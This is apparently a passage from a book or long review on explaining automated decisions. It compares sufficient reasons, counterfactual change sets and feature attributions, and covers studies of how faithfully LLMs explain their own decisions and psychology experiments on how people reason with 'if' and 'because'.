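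Under the points formula (2 per $10,000 of income, −3 per $10,000 of debt, −4 per late payment, pass mark 4), the refused applicant could have got the loan by changing income alone, debt alone or the late payment alone. A sufficient reason must include a feature from each of these three change sets, so the only sufficient reason is that the applicant earns $40,000, owes $10,000 and has paid late once. Income and payment record alone don't guarantee refusal, because an applicant with the same income and payment record but no debt gets 4 points, which is enough to pass.

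With two grounds for refusal, the lists are swapped. Each ground is a sufficient reason by itself, and a change set has to overlap with both, so the only change set is the pair of grounds.

| | Sufficient reasons | Minimal change sets |
|---|---|---|
| Points-based refusal | {income, debt, late payment} | {income}, {debt}, {late payment} |
| Refusal on two grounds | {income}, {bankruptcy} | {income, bankruptcy} |

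Neither form is always shorter. Counterfactuals are short when the refusal depended on every fact, and factual explanations are short when any one fact was enough to cause it.

The translation requires the complete list. An applicant who learns only that an income of $55,000 would have been enough can infer that income is part of every sufficient reason, but not which other facts are.

The lists also leave out amounts. Suppose the applicant had paid late twice and so had a score of −3. Either an income of $75,000 or a clean payment record would have brought approval, but clearing the debt would have raised the score only to 0. Debt is therefore in no minimal change set. It is also in no sufficient reason, since the income and the two late payments guarantee refusal without it. According to *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022), a feature appears in some sufficient reason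 exactly when it appears in some minimal change set. Yet clearing the debt would still help this applicant, because they would then need an income of $60,000 instead of $75,000. The theorem covers which features can reverse a decision, but not the thresholds that make a counterfactual useful.

There are two more limits. Numerical features must first be divided into intervals. And when a system has more than two outcomes, the duality holds only for a change to some other outcome, not to a particular one. For example, if a lender can approve, refuse or ask for a guarantor, an applicant who wants outright approval needs a separate calculation.

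Ignatiev and colleagues computed every explanation of both kinds for 17,811 cases from six public datasets to see how long the explanations are in practice. The models were ensembles of small decision trees.

| Dataset | Average length: sufficient reasons | Average length: change sets | Average number per case: sufficient reasons | Average number per case: change sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 5.3 | 2.4 | 9.4 | 11.9 |
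| Lending Club (loans) | 1.9 | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Recidivism | 6.4 | 2.6 | 16.4 | 21.1 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 3.8 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| German credit | 7.5 | 3.6 | 59.2 | 66.8 |
| Spambase (email) | 4.6 | 2.3 | 8.1 | 10.6 |

Change sets were shorter than sufficient reasons on all six datasets. Ignatiev and colleagues suggest that users may prefer them for that reason, but they didn't ask any users. Change sets were also more numerous. In the German credit data, applicants had an average of 67 change sets and 59 sufficient reasons, far too many of either to list in a letter.

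Counterfactuals are faster to compute. A program can find one change set using a number of logic-solver queries that grows logarithmically with the number of features, while the known methods for finding one sufficient reason need at least a linear number in the worst case. For a single decision tree, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) gives a method that lists all minimal change sets in polynomial time, which is not possible in general for sufficient reasons.

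### Attributions and the effect of a change

A feature attribution isn't a sufficient reason, and it can mislead people who read it as advice. Suppose the points-based lender explains its refusal by comparing the applicant with its average applicant, who earns $60,000, owes $10,000 and has never paid late. The average applicant gets 9 points and the refused applicant gets 1. The attribution divides this difference into −4 for income, −4 for the late payment and 0 for debt, since both owe the same amount. Clearing the debt would add 3 points and win approval, but a reader could easily conclude from the 0 that debt had nothing to do with the refusal.

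The arithmetic is correct. The zero means that the applicant's debt is average, not that the lender ignores debt. A reader who knew the baseline could recover part of the formula. An income $20,000 below average lowered the score by 4 points, so each $10,000 of income changes it by 2. The reader couldn't work out the weight on debt this way, because the applicant's debt doesn't differ from the average.

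With more complex models, careful reading doesn't help either. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved this for every attribution method with two properties. One is completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the difference between the output for this case and the average output for the baseline:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}\,[f(X)]$$

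Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution of feature $j$, and $X$ is a case drawn from the baseline. For the refused applicant, both sides equal −8. The other property, linearity, requires that if a model only adds up separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depend on its own function alone. Two of the most widely used methods have both properties. SHAP averages a feature's contribution over the possible combinations of the other features, and Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight path from the baseline to the case.

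In the theorem, a user sees the attributions and has to decide between two hypotheses about the model near this case, such as "a higher value of this feature raises the output" and "a higher value lowers it". Specificity is how often the user correctly keeps the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is how often they correctly reject it when the second is true. Both are for the least favourable model. However the user reads the attributions,

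$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, which already reaches this limit.

A lender that looks only at income shows why. The baseline customer earns $60,000 and gets 5 points, while the applicant earns $40,000 and gets 1. In one model, the score rises steadily between these incomes, so a $5,000 raise would bring the applicant to 2 points. In another, the score falls to 0 at $45,000 and then climbs to 5. Completeness requires income's attribution to be −4 in both models, although the raise helps the applicant in the first and hurts in the second. The general proof works similarly. Altering a model far from the case can give a feature any attribution without changing the model's behaviour near the case.

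The theorem requires that the feature can vary around its actual value, that the baseline includes values outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions with such bends. Neural networks usually meet the last condition, but linear models do not. The theorem also does not apply to methods that use only the model's slope at the actual case. That slope gives the right answer for a small enough change.

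It is also a worst-case result, which shows that misleading models exist but not that a particular lender has one. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approvals, and used attributions to guess whether raising a feature would raise the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only inputs close to the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

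Ignatiev and colleagues found more encouraging results with SHAP. One of their models distinguished real handwritten digits from computer-generated ones. For each of 100 images, they took the pixels that appeared in the 100 smallest change sets and the same number of pixels with the largest SHAP values. On average, the two selections shared 40 per cent of their pixels. For a model that distinguished threes from fives, the overlap was 60 per cent. With 784 pixels to choose from, this is far above chance, but many pixels still appeared in only one of the selections. The change sets also helped explain why SHAP had marked pixels at the edge of the image as important. Changing just one of them could reverse the decision, because the generator tended to leave grey specks there and the model had learned to use them.

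Correlated features cause further problems, including for reason codes, which rank features. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If income and rent rise and fall together, one model may rely mostly on income and an equally accurate one mostly on rent. A ranking faithful to the first model is wrong about the second, so a lender that retrains its model might give the same applicant a different main reason. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single features fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and proposes attributions to whole groups instead.

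None of this counts against factual explanations in general. A person given a sufficient reason can correctly infer that the refusal will stand unless at least one of the listed facts changes. The applicant with two late payments could learn from it that paying off the debt alone would not reverse the refusal. For people who have only attributions and want to know what a change would do, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input and running the model again, many times if necessary, which amounts to asking counterfactual questions. By their formula, for a model whose output changes no faster than its input, five random trials would detect a 1 per cent response to a 5 per cent change in one feature 92 per cent of the time. For ten features together, a detection rate above 90 per cent would take roughly 20,000 trials.

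### Similar applicants, opposite advice

Two people with almost the same data would expect almost the same advice, but a weakness of counterfactuals is that no method can always give it to them. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven, 2022) treats a counterfactual as a kind of attribution, an arrow from the applicant's actual data to the altered data. It proves that, for some models, no method can produce arrows that both point towards an approved case whenever one is within the applicant's reach and change only gradually as the data change.

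Suppose a bank offers only small loans of up to $10,000 and large ones of at least $30,000, and customers can change their request by at most $12,000. Someone who asks for $17,000 can get a loan only by asking for less, and someone who asks for $23,000 only by asking for more. If the bank's advice changes gradually between these two requests, at some point it must be to change nothing, which would fail a customer who could have had a loan by moving in either direction. The usual method recommends the nearest approved amount, so its advice jumps at $20,000. A customer who asks for $19,900 is told to ask for $9,900 less, and one who asks for $20,100 is told to ask for $9,900 more.

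The jump happens where several counterfactuals are equally near. Fokkema and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, the nearest counterfactual changes gradually everywhere else. Exact ties may be rare, but they affect everyone close to one, because a slight difference in a person's data then leads to very different advice. The problem disappears if the approved cases form a convex region, meaning that any blend of two approved applicants would also be approved. The points-based lender has such a region. Fokkema and colleagues expect trouble with most models more complicated than this lender's, including decision trees and neural networks.

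Where the two requirements conflict, the authors would give up the requirement that advice change gradually, because they consider unhelpful advice worse than advice that changes abruptly. SHAP and several other attribution methods sometimes give unhelpful advice. One test, inspired by an author's trouble getting a photograph accepted for a Dutch railway card, used a program that rejects portraits with too little contrast between the person and the background. For one rejected picture, every method the authors tried gave a flat map with no usable advice, although darkening the background would have got the picture accepted.

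A better solution is to offer several options. The bank could tell everyone near $20,000 that they may ask for $10,000 or less, or for $30,000 or more, and these options need not change abruptly from one customer to the next. But the average German credit applicant has 67 change sets, so somebody still has to decide which few to show. The lender makes that choice and also decides what counts as near, so the mathematics does nothing to prevent the "explanation hacking" that worries Huang and Grote.

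A dishonest lender could go further and design the model itself so that the search for counterfactuals goes wrong. *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) shows that this is possible with four common search methods, including the one from Wachter and colleagues. These methods move step by step from the applicant's data towards approval and stop when they can't improve the result, even if they are still far from the nearest approved case. A small change in the starting point can lead to a very different result. A lender could exploit this to give favoured customers an easy route to approval and everyone else a hard one.

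The resulting counterfactuals may all be true, in that each change would reverse the decision, but they mislead people by implying that no easier change exists. The paper's proposed remedy is a search guaranteed to return the best result. Logic solvers like those of Ignatiev and colleagues can provide such a guarantee for small models, at least about which features have to change.

### Checking an explanation by running the model again

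An auditor with access to the model can check a counterfactual by running the model once on the altered data. If the answer at $55,000 is still a refusal, the explanation was false.

A sufficient reason is harder to confirm. One run can refute it, for example if an auditor keeps the applicant's income and debt, deletes the late payment and gets an approval. But to confirm that certain facts guarantee a refusal, the auditor has to check every combination of the other features or have a solver prove that none leads to approval. A feature attribution doesn't predict the result of any single change, so no single run can contradict it. For example, the attribution of 0 for debt was correct even though clearing the debt reversed the decision.

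This advantage applies only to checking whether the change works. Showing that $55,000 is the smallest sufficient income takes more runs, and showing that no easier combination of changes exists takes a full search. The applicant usually can't do any of these checks, because the lender has the model.

### Language models on their own decisions

The difference between a true counterfactual and a nearest one matters when a language model makes the decision. Users can ask the model what would have changed its answer, and it will give a fluent reply, but that reply may not come from a search of the model's decision boundary. Researchers therefore test the reply by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

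Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, did this with seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models had to predict:

- whether a person earns more than $50,000, from age and education
- whether a house costs more than $1.5 million, from its area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors
- whether a patient has heart disease, from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol

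Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible cases, so the researchers could collect each model's prediction for every case and find the true nearest counterfactual.

Models that were simply asked for a counterfactual nearly always gave one that reversed their prediction, but the change was much larger than necessary. All of o3's counterfactuals reversed its prediction, but on average they overshot the nearest one by 16 per cent of the greatest possible distance on the income task, 42 per cent on houses and 50 per cent on heart disease. When asked what would make a house expensive, 46 per cent of the time o3 described the largest house in the dataset, with five bedrooms, four bathrooms, four floors and 10,000 square feet, which is true but gives the user almost no information. Across all models and tasks, only 2.9 per cent of the counterfactuals were the nearest possible.

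The researchers then asked the models for the smallest change that would reverse the prediction. Most of the resulting counterfactuals did not reverse it. On the income task, the share that did fell from 97 to 36 per cent on average. The models found the exact nearest counterfactual more often than before, in 14.9 per cent of cases, but no model exceeded 32 per cent on any task. An applicant who made the suggested change would often still be refused.

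Mayne and colleagues looked for the cause. Poor arithmetic can't be the whole explanation, because o3 picked the nearest of four candidates correctly every time in a separate test. Unstable predictions can't be either, because 91 per cent of Llama 3.3 70B's failed counterfactuals on the income task failed under all 50 rewordings of the task. Thirty samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 suggested a more likely cause. The model computed distances well but treated the decision as some outside system's and never worked out what it would itself predict. Explicitly telling it to do so raised its success rate on the house task only from 21 to 23 per cent.

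All seven models are now well behind the best ones. Mayne and colleagues saw no clear relation between a model's general ability and its results, but later work found one between size and results. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) tested ten LLaMA-3 and Qwen-2.5 models, with between one billion and just over 70 billion parameters, on judging whether a film review is positive and whether one sentence follows from another. With each doubling of model size, the share of counterfactuals that reversed the model's own answer rose by 12 percentage points.

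The two results are compatible. The smallest model that Mayne and colleagues used had 27 billion parameters, so they did not test weaker ones. The tasks also differ, since replacing "terrible" with "great" reverses the judgement of a review without locating a threshold. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text remained, not the distance to the nearest possible counterfactual, which nobody can compute for free text. Their larger models were better at producing counterfactuals that worked, which the models Mayne and colleagues tested could already do.

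Kalyvas and colleagues also combined the two forms by having the model first name the main evidence for its answer and then alter that evidence. The edits became smaller and closer to the passages that human annotators had marked as decisive, but fewer of them reversed the answer. Starting from a factual explanation made the counterfactuals look better to people but less accurate about the model.

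Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024) compared the forms directly in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* They asked models for a counterfactual, for the words that had mattered most, and for a version of the text with the decisive words blacked out, and checked each answer by giving the model the altered text. When the task was judging sentiment, counterfactuals were the most faithful form for Llama 2, lists of important words for Mistral, and blacked-out texts for Falcon 40B. The ranking also changed with the task. These are old models, but the result gives no reason to expect one form to be the most faithful for every model and task.

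An ordinary stated reason is harder to test than a counterfactual, because the researcher must first work out what it implies. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, found a case where the implication is clear. Models chose among candidate answers and gave a reason for rejecting another, usually that its description lacked some fact. One model rejected a film because the description did not mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence with a year of death, the model switched to that film. Adding an irrelevant sentence of about the same length did not change the choice.

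The results were mixed. For three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and four candidates, adding the missing fact affected the choice more than adding an irrelevant sentence, with an odds ratio of 3.6. There was no clear difference for three other models, or for the original three with six candidates. An irrelevant sentence also had more effect when Rastogi added it to the description of the candidate that the model had named than to that of one it had not mentioned, so some of the effect came from drawing attention to a candidate, regardless of the sentence's content. In a pilot, about a third of the specific complaints were false because the description already contained the fact that the model had called missing.

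Stated reasons can be informative without passing a test of this kind. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether these reasons help an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. A second model makes the predictions with and without the explanation, and the difference in accuracy shows how much the explanation helps. The paper concludes that explanations help. Its method resembles psychologists' test of prediction accuracy, with a model in place of the human participant.

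Any test of whether an explanation is faithful has to allow for chance, because a language model can give different answers to the same input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that one run is not enough. If a lender uses a language model, even "you would have been approved at $55,000" may need a probability attached. An auditor can estimate that probability only by running the same altered application many times.

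## How people reason with "if" and with "because"

Experiments can test whether readers miss the "if" that a "because" implies. Psychologists were studying how people understand both words long before anyone proposed explaining AI decisions with counterfactuals. Participants in these studies heard and read about roses, zoo animals and car crashes.

### One possibility or two

Byrne explains the difference with the theory of mental models, which holds that people understand a sentence by imagining situations in which it is true. Working memory is limited, so they start with as few situations as they can. "Because I had extra time, I got high marks" at first brings to mind only one situation, in which the speaker had extra time and got high marks. Listeners can later consider what would have happened without the extra time. "If I had had extra time, I would have got high marks" immediately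 brings to mind both the alternative, with the extra time and the high marks, and what actually happened, with neither.

On this account, an applicant who reads that the lender refused because their income was $40,000 thinks of that income and the refusal. An applicant who reads that $55,000 would have been enough thinks of both approval at $55,000 and the actual refusal. The second applicant has more to reason with, but needs more mental effort to keep both possibilities in mind and remember which one is real.

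Eye movements can help check this, since people tend to look at whatever a sentence makes them think of. *Orenes et al. on eyetracking causal and counterfactual negation* (Khemlani, 2022) reports two such experiments by Isabel Orenes, Orlando Espino and Byrne. Participants heard counterfactuals such as "if she had arrived early, she would have bought roses" and causal sentences such as "because she arrived early, she bought roses". *No effect of negation in counterfactual conditionals* (Orenes, 2020) describes the design, in which participants looked at four printed options as they listened: roses, carnations, no roses and no carnations.

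For a causal sentence, participants looked only at the words for what had happened. For a counterfactual, they looked first at "roses", the imagined alternative, and later at "no roses", the facts. They looked at the facts more overall. When an opening sentence said that the shopper was choosing between roses and carnations, participants looked mainly at the facts, probably because "no roses" then implied that the shopper had bought carnations.

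These results fit Byrne's account, but people don't always think of the facts. Orenes, García-Madruga and colleagues (2019), in *The Comprehension of Counterfactual Conditionals*, used pictures with sentences such as "if there had been oranges then there would have been pears". Evcen and Wittenberg (2022), in *Making the Question Under Discussion explicit shifts counterfactual interpretation*, report that only about half of those participants considered the facts. They repeated the experiment in English over webcams and got usable data from 54 people. Participants who heard "if there had been zebras, then there would have been lions" mostly looked at the picture of zebras and lions, much as they did when they heard "if there are zebras, then there are lions".

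In a second experiment, with another 54 people, Evcen and Wittenberg asked after each sentence what a listener at the zoo should expect. Participants now turned more quickly to the picture of the facts, in which the zebras and lions were crossed out. Even so, only 20 people chose that picture, while 34 chose the one with the animals, although the counterfactual implies there were none. Evcen and Wittenberg conclude that people think about the facts behind a counterfactual when the conversation makes them relevant, rather than automatically.

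A lender's explanation differs from their sentences because a loan decision depends on income, whereas lions don't depend on zebras. People may find the facts easier to recover when there is such a link. A refused applicant also knows the facts already and has approval in mind because they applied for it, so they are already thinking about both outcomes whichever wording they read. But a because-sentence may still fail to make them think of a different income.

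### More inferences, including invalid ones

People who have two possibilities in mind should draw more conclusions. Byrne and Tasso (1999), in *Deductive reasoning with factual, possible and counterfactual conditionals*, tested this in four experiments that compared what people inferred from the counterfactual "If Linda had been in Dublin then Cathy would have been in Galway" and the factual "If Linda was in Dublin then Cathy was in Galway". The counterfactual led people to draw more of the inferences that depend on the possibility that Linda was not in Dublin and Cathy was not in Galway.

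One such inference, from "Cathy was not in Galway" to "Linda was not in Dublin", is valid. Another, from "Linda was not in Dublin" to "Cathy was not in Galway", is invalid because Cathy could have gone there anyway. An applicant who reads that $55,000 would have been enough could make the same mistake and conclude that anyone who earns less will be refused. At the points-based lender this is false, since the applicant could also have got the loan on $40,000 by clearing the debt. A wording that encourages more inferences may also encourage more errors.

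Byrne and Tasso compared two "if" sentences, one factual and one counterfactual, but did not test a "because" sentence. Mandel (2003), in *Effect of Counterfactual and Factual Thinking on Causal Judgments*, objects that their factual sentence leaves open where Linda was, while the counterfactual implies that she was not in Dublin. People may have drawn fewer inferences from the factual sentence because they were less sure what had happened. Mandel suggests comparing sentences that both make clear what happened, such as "Given that Smith had high cholesterol, he had a heart attack" and a counterfactual saying that Smith would not have had one without the high cholesterol. A "because" sentence makes clear what happened in the same way as a "given that" sentence.

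Mandel also tested whether counterfactual thinking affects people's judgements about causes more than factual thinking does. In one experiment, 192 students recalled a conflict with somebody and thought about either their own actions or the other person's. Some considered what that person could have done differently, and the rest considered what that person had done that led to the conflict. They then rated how far that person had caused the conflict, could have prevented it, was to blame for it and had control over it, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.31 after counterfactual thinking and 0.36 after factual thinking. For conflicts no more than a month old, factual thinking led to clearly higher ratings, averaging 0.66 against −0.52 after counterfactual thinking.

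A second experiment, with 96 students, included a group with no instruction about what to think. This group's ratings of another person's role averaged −0.14, compared with 1.36 after counterfactual thinking and 1.16 after factual thinking. Both kinds of thinking raised the ratings, and the difference between them was not significant. A third experiment, in which 160 students read about a car accident, also found no significant difference between the two. The ratings measured how responsible people seemed, not how well students understood how something works, and the groups in the second experiment were small. Still, the results don't support the idea that people see causes better when they think in counterfactuals.

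### The drunk driver and the other route home

So far the two wordings have had roughly the same content, but people often choose different content for each when the choice is theirs. *Counterfactual Thinking and Ascriptions of Cause and Preventability* (Mandel and Lehman, 1996) reports three studies with written scenarios, in which people's counterfactual thoughts overlapped mainly with their ideas about how the outcome could have been prevented. In a typical story, a drunk driver hits the car of a man on his way home. People name the drunk driver when asked for the cause, but when asked to imagine how things could have been different, they say that the man could have driven home another way.

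Mandel and Spellman (1999), in *When Possibility Informs Reality*, say that people thinking about causes look for things that vary with the outcome, as drunk driving does with crashes, while people thinking about counterfactuals look for ways to prevent a bad or uncommon outcome. After a crash, for example, someone might think that taking another route would have prevented it, even though changing routes doesn't prevent crashes in general.

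The two answers can differ even more when an outcome has several sufficient causes. Mandel describes an earlier experiment about a man who is poisoned and then has an unrelated car crash. Participants judged the crash to be the main cause of his death, followed by the poison. But when asked to imagine how he could have survived, they most often said he could have stayed out of organised crime, which they did not consider a good explanation of his death. The applicant with both a low income and a bankruptcy might think "if only I hadn't lost my job". Keeping the job could have removed both grounds for refusal, but the lender's model may contain no information about it.

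People's definitions of a cause are also closer to a sufficient reason than to a minimal change set. In another study that Mandel reports, nearly everyone asked to define causality said something like "if the cause is present, the effect will occur". Only a small minority added that the effect won't occur without the cause.

An applicant may therefore want to know both why the lender refused and what they could have done about it, and the best answers may name different features. For example, the late payment may be the best answer to the first question, and the debt the best answer to the second. This is a reason to give both answers, but it doesn't show that "if" or "because" is easier to understand, since a lender can mention any feature with either wording.

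Asking how an outcome could have been prevented, instead of what caused it, also carries a risk. Mandel reports that readers of a story about a car accident tended to imagine changing the behaviour of whichever character they had been told to identify with. A refused applicant sees the decision from their own side, so they may look for something they did wrong when the fault lies in the lender's data or rules. Similarly, after an accident at work, managers often choose remedies aimed at what a worker did and overlook workplace conditions.

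### What people think of unprompted, and what they do next

Warren and colleagues report from earlier research that when people reflect on an imagined bad event, they spontaneously produce twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts. They produce counterfactuals more often about events that someone could control, and causal explanations more often about events they did not expect. Their counterfactuals focus on specific factors, while their causal explanations also include general ones.

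Byrne's account can explain why people produce fewer counterfactuals, since these take more mental effort. Another possible reason is that a general cause is useful in more situations. Neither reason shows which kind of explanation people would rather receive, because someone who would never have thought of a threshold may still be glad to learn it. When people think of counterfactuals unprompted, they change normal events as often as exceptional ones, but not when an experimenter tells them to imagine alternatives. Experiments that rely on such instructions may therefore misrepresent everyday thinking.

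Counterfactual thoughts often follow a failure, and the psychologists Neal Roese and Kai Epstude hold that these thoughts prepare people to do better next time. A student who thinks "I would have got high marks if I had studied more" can form the intention "I will study more" and act on it. If people learn from their mistakes this way, a counterfactual explanation from a lender might also give a refused applicant a plan.

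Some evidence, including experiments by Rachel Smallman and Roese, supports the step from thought to intention. The step also fits the theory that people think of counterfactuals more often when events were controllable. But an intention may not change behaviour, and people often use counterfactuals to excuse a poor performance. A student who thinks "I would have passed if the exam had been fair" has no reason to study more. The same goes for an applicant who thinks "I would have got the loan if the bank had looked at my case properly", although that thought could be a reason to complain.

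In Mandel's second experiment, students thought about their own part in a recent event and rated how far they had caused or controlled it. Their ratings were about the same after counterfactual thinking, after factual thinking and with no instruction. This is a further reason for caution, because if counterfactuals motivate people by showing them that they had control, counterfactual thinking should have raised these ratings. However, the students had probably thought about these events many times already, and Mandel did not measure what they did afterwards.

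### "Because" as advice

A because-sentence can also tell people what to change. Suppose a car keeps failing to start, and a friend finds worn spark plugs, which often cause the problem, and a damaged timing belt, which rarely does. The owner wants to pay for only one repair. If the mechanic asks why the engine failed, the owner has a good reason to answer "because of the spark plugs", even though the belt could be responsible.

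In *Do as I explain*, Kirfel, Harding and colleagues (2024) tested whether people choose explanations in this way. They gave 590 participants a game with two switches. The blue switch turned on 80 per cent of the time and the orange one 20 per cent. In one version, the team won a point only if both switches turned on, and both did. A teammate then asked why they had scored. This teammate would be able to turn on one switch in the next round, but did not know how reliable each one was. Participants could answer "because the blue switch turned on" or "because the orange switch turned on", or say that both explanations were equally good.

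Both switches were needed, so both answers are true. But the blue switch usually comes on by itself, so turning on the orange one would give the team an 80 per cent chance of another point. Turning on the blue one would give only a 20 per cent chance, so orange is the helpful answer. The most helpful answer varied across other versions, in which one switch was enough, the team was trying to avoid losing points, or the teammate could only change a switch's probability.

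Kirfel and colleagues modelled the probability that a speaker gives explanation $u$ in situation $w$ as

$$P(u \mid w) \propto \exp\bigl[\beta\,\bigl(\lambda\,U_{\text{relevance}}(u) + (1-\lambda)\,U_{\text{accuracy}}(u)\bigr)\bigr]$$

Relevance is how well the teammate can expect to do by acting on the switch named. Accuracy favours treating both switches as causes when both are. The weight of relevance compared with accuracy is $\lambda$, and $\beta$ sets how consistently speakers choose the best answer. With $\lambda$ fitted at 0.84, the model's predictions correlated at 0.81 with participants' choices, compared with 0.61 for relevance alone and 0.47 for accuracy alone. So people mostly picked the cause that would be most useful to act on, but they were more willing to call the two switches equal when explaining than when choosing a switch for themselves.

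This is evidence about speakers. The model assumes that the teammate will act on the switch named, but the experiment did not test whether listeners do. In related work on listeners, Kirfel, Icard and Gerstenberg argue in *Learning from explanations* that a because-sentence can also convey whether the cause it names is normal or unusual. A teammate who hears "because the orange switch turned on" could infer that orange is the unreliable switch and needs help. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) extends this approach into a general theory that attributes many familiar features of good explanations to the ordinary workings of conversation.

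If listeners make such inferences, the missing "if" in a factual explanation matters less than Byrne's account suggests. But the inference works only when the speaker has chosen the cause with the listener's options in mind, and software that ranks features by their contribution does not select causes this way. That is why the points-based lender's attribution of 0 for debt, though correct, was misleading as advice.

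### From one's own life to a lender's decision

Findings about sentences probably apply to automated decisions better than findings about regret and learning do. "If" and "because" have the same grammar whether a sentence is about roses or loans, although familiarity with the topic may affect which possibilities people can imagine. Celar and Byrne included both a familiar and an unfamiliar topic in their AI experiments for this reason.

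Counterfactual thoughts about one's own life serve purposes that a lender's letter may not. For example, Byrne (2016) reports that people find their choice of college or friends more meaningful after imagining how things could have turned out differently. This has no obvious equivalent in a credit decision. Students can also usually decide to study more, but loan applicants can't simply decide to earn $15,000 more.

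The two cases also differ in where the information comes from. A student who thinks "if only I had studied" already believes that studying helps, so they may learn nothing new from the thought. An applicant may learn from the lender's counterfactual that income mattered and how much would have been enough. If the applicant then does better, the reason may be this new information rather than the word "if".

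## Experiments that change only the wording

To test whether the word "if" helps, an experimenter has to give two groups the same facts about the same decisions and vary only the wording. The closest attempts come from researchers in Dublin, who used an imaginary app about drinking and driving. Earlier studies tested more broadly whether people learn more from hearing why a system did one thing or why it did not do another.

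### "Why", "why not" and rules

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) compared answers to several kinds of question, including "why", "why not" and "what if", about systems that respond automatically to a user's circumstances. According to Warren and colleagues' summary, the counterfactual "what if" explanations did not improve people's performance appreciably more than the other kinds.

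Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) also report in *Evaluating XAI* that rules in the same study helped people understand the system, especially when the rules explained why it had behaved as it did rather than why it had not behaved in some other way. The early evidence therefore showed no advantage for counterfactuals and slightly favoured factual explanations.

Van der Waa and colleagues' study doesn't separate counterfactual explanations from factual ones, though it is sometimes cited as a test of counterfactuals. Healthy volunteers imagined having type 1 diabetes and received advice from a fictitious system on whether to take more or less insulin than usual. One group got rules, which might give the current temperature as the reason for a lower dose, then add the temperature at which the system would have advised a normal one. Such a rule combines a factual explanation with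 a counterfactual one, as Wachter and colleagues did in 2017. Another group got two similar past cases, one on each side of the decision boundary, and a third got no explanation.

In the first experiment, 45 people saw 18 situations with the system's advice, then predicted its advice in 30 new situations and picked the factor that had decided it. The group given rules picked the right factor more often, although people given no explanation were already right nearly 70 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. But neither kind of explanation significantly improved people's predictions of the advice. Several participants said afterwards that they had found it hard to apply what they had read to new situations.

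In the second experiment, with another 45 people, the system was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, it treated heat as a reason for a higher dose only above 31°C, when the correct threshold was 26°C. Participants could learn about such errors from feedback in a practice phase. The rules also showed the system's threshold, so an attentive reader could have caught the mistake. Yet both groups that received explanations followed the system's advice more often than the group without them, and neither made significantly more correct decisions.

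These results are rough because each group had only 15 people. The difference between rules and no explanation barely reached significance (p = .049), and only after the researchers excluded one participant who had mostly ignored the advice. Still, the experiment raises the possibility that a contrastive explanation increases reliance without helping people tell good advice from bad.

*Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) offers more support for contrast. It compares "unilateral" explanations, which list all the features behind the AI's choice, with contrastive ones, which highlight how that choice differs from the one a person would probably have made. As the title states, contrastive explanations can improve people's decision-making skills. This supports choosing facts based on what the reader expects, whether or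 not the explanation is phrased as a counterfactual.

### Eighty drinkers and an app

Warren and colleagues compared the two wordings directly. The 127 participants were told that they were testing SafeLimit, an app that decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five features: units of alcohol, body weight, length of the drinking period, gender, and whether the person had a full or empty stomach. It was based on the Widmark equation, a standard approximation of blood alcohol content.

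In the training phase, participants saw 40 drinkers one at a time and judged whether each was over or under the limit. After each answer, they saw the app's decision with a sentence below it. For a woman called Sarah who had drunk 4 units, the sentence depended on the participant's group:

- The counterfactual group read that Sarah would have been under the limit if she had drunk 3 units instead of 4.
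- The causal group read "Sarah is over the limit because she drank 4 units."
- The control group read only that she was over the limit.

In the test phase, participants judged 40 new drinkers without feedback or explanations. At the end, they filled in two questionnaires, one about satisfaction with the explanations and one about trust in the app. Each had eight items rated from 1 to 5, so totals could range from 8 to 40.

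| Group | Correct judgements | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (41 people) | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal (43 people) | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control (43 people) | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Warren and colleagues had predicted that counterfactuals would improve accuracy more than causal explanations. The average participant got about 51 of the 80 drinkers right with counterfactuals, 49 with causal explanations and 47 with neither. Only the difference between 51 and 47 was statistically significant, although the order of the three groups was consistent enough across the materials for Warren and colleagues to report a reliable trend.

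This is weak evidence that the two wordings are equally good. The researchers chose the number of participants to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could easily have missed a small one. Given how much individuals varied, the true difference could plausibly be anything from 1.5 percentage points in favour of "because" to about 6 points in favour of "if", and even 6 points would be fewer than five drinkers in 80.

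The ratings differed much more. Participants were clearly more satisfied with counterfactuals than with because-sentences, and counterfactuals also led them to trust the app more. But neither group's ratings differed significantly from those of the control group, which read no explanation. For satisfaction, because-sentences scored 3 points below the control and counterfactuals 2 points above it, so most of the gap came from people disliking the because-sentences.

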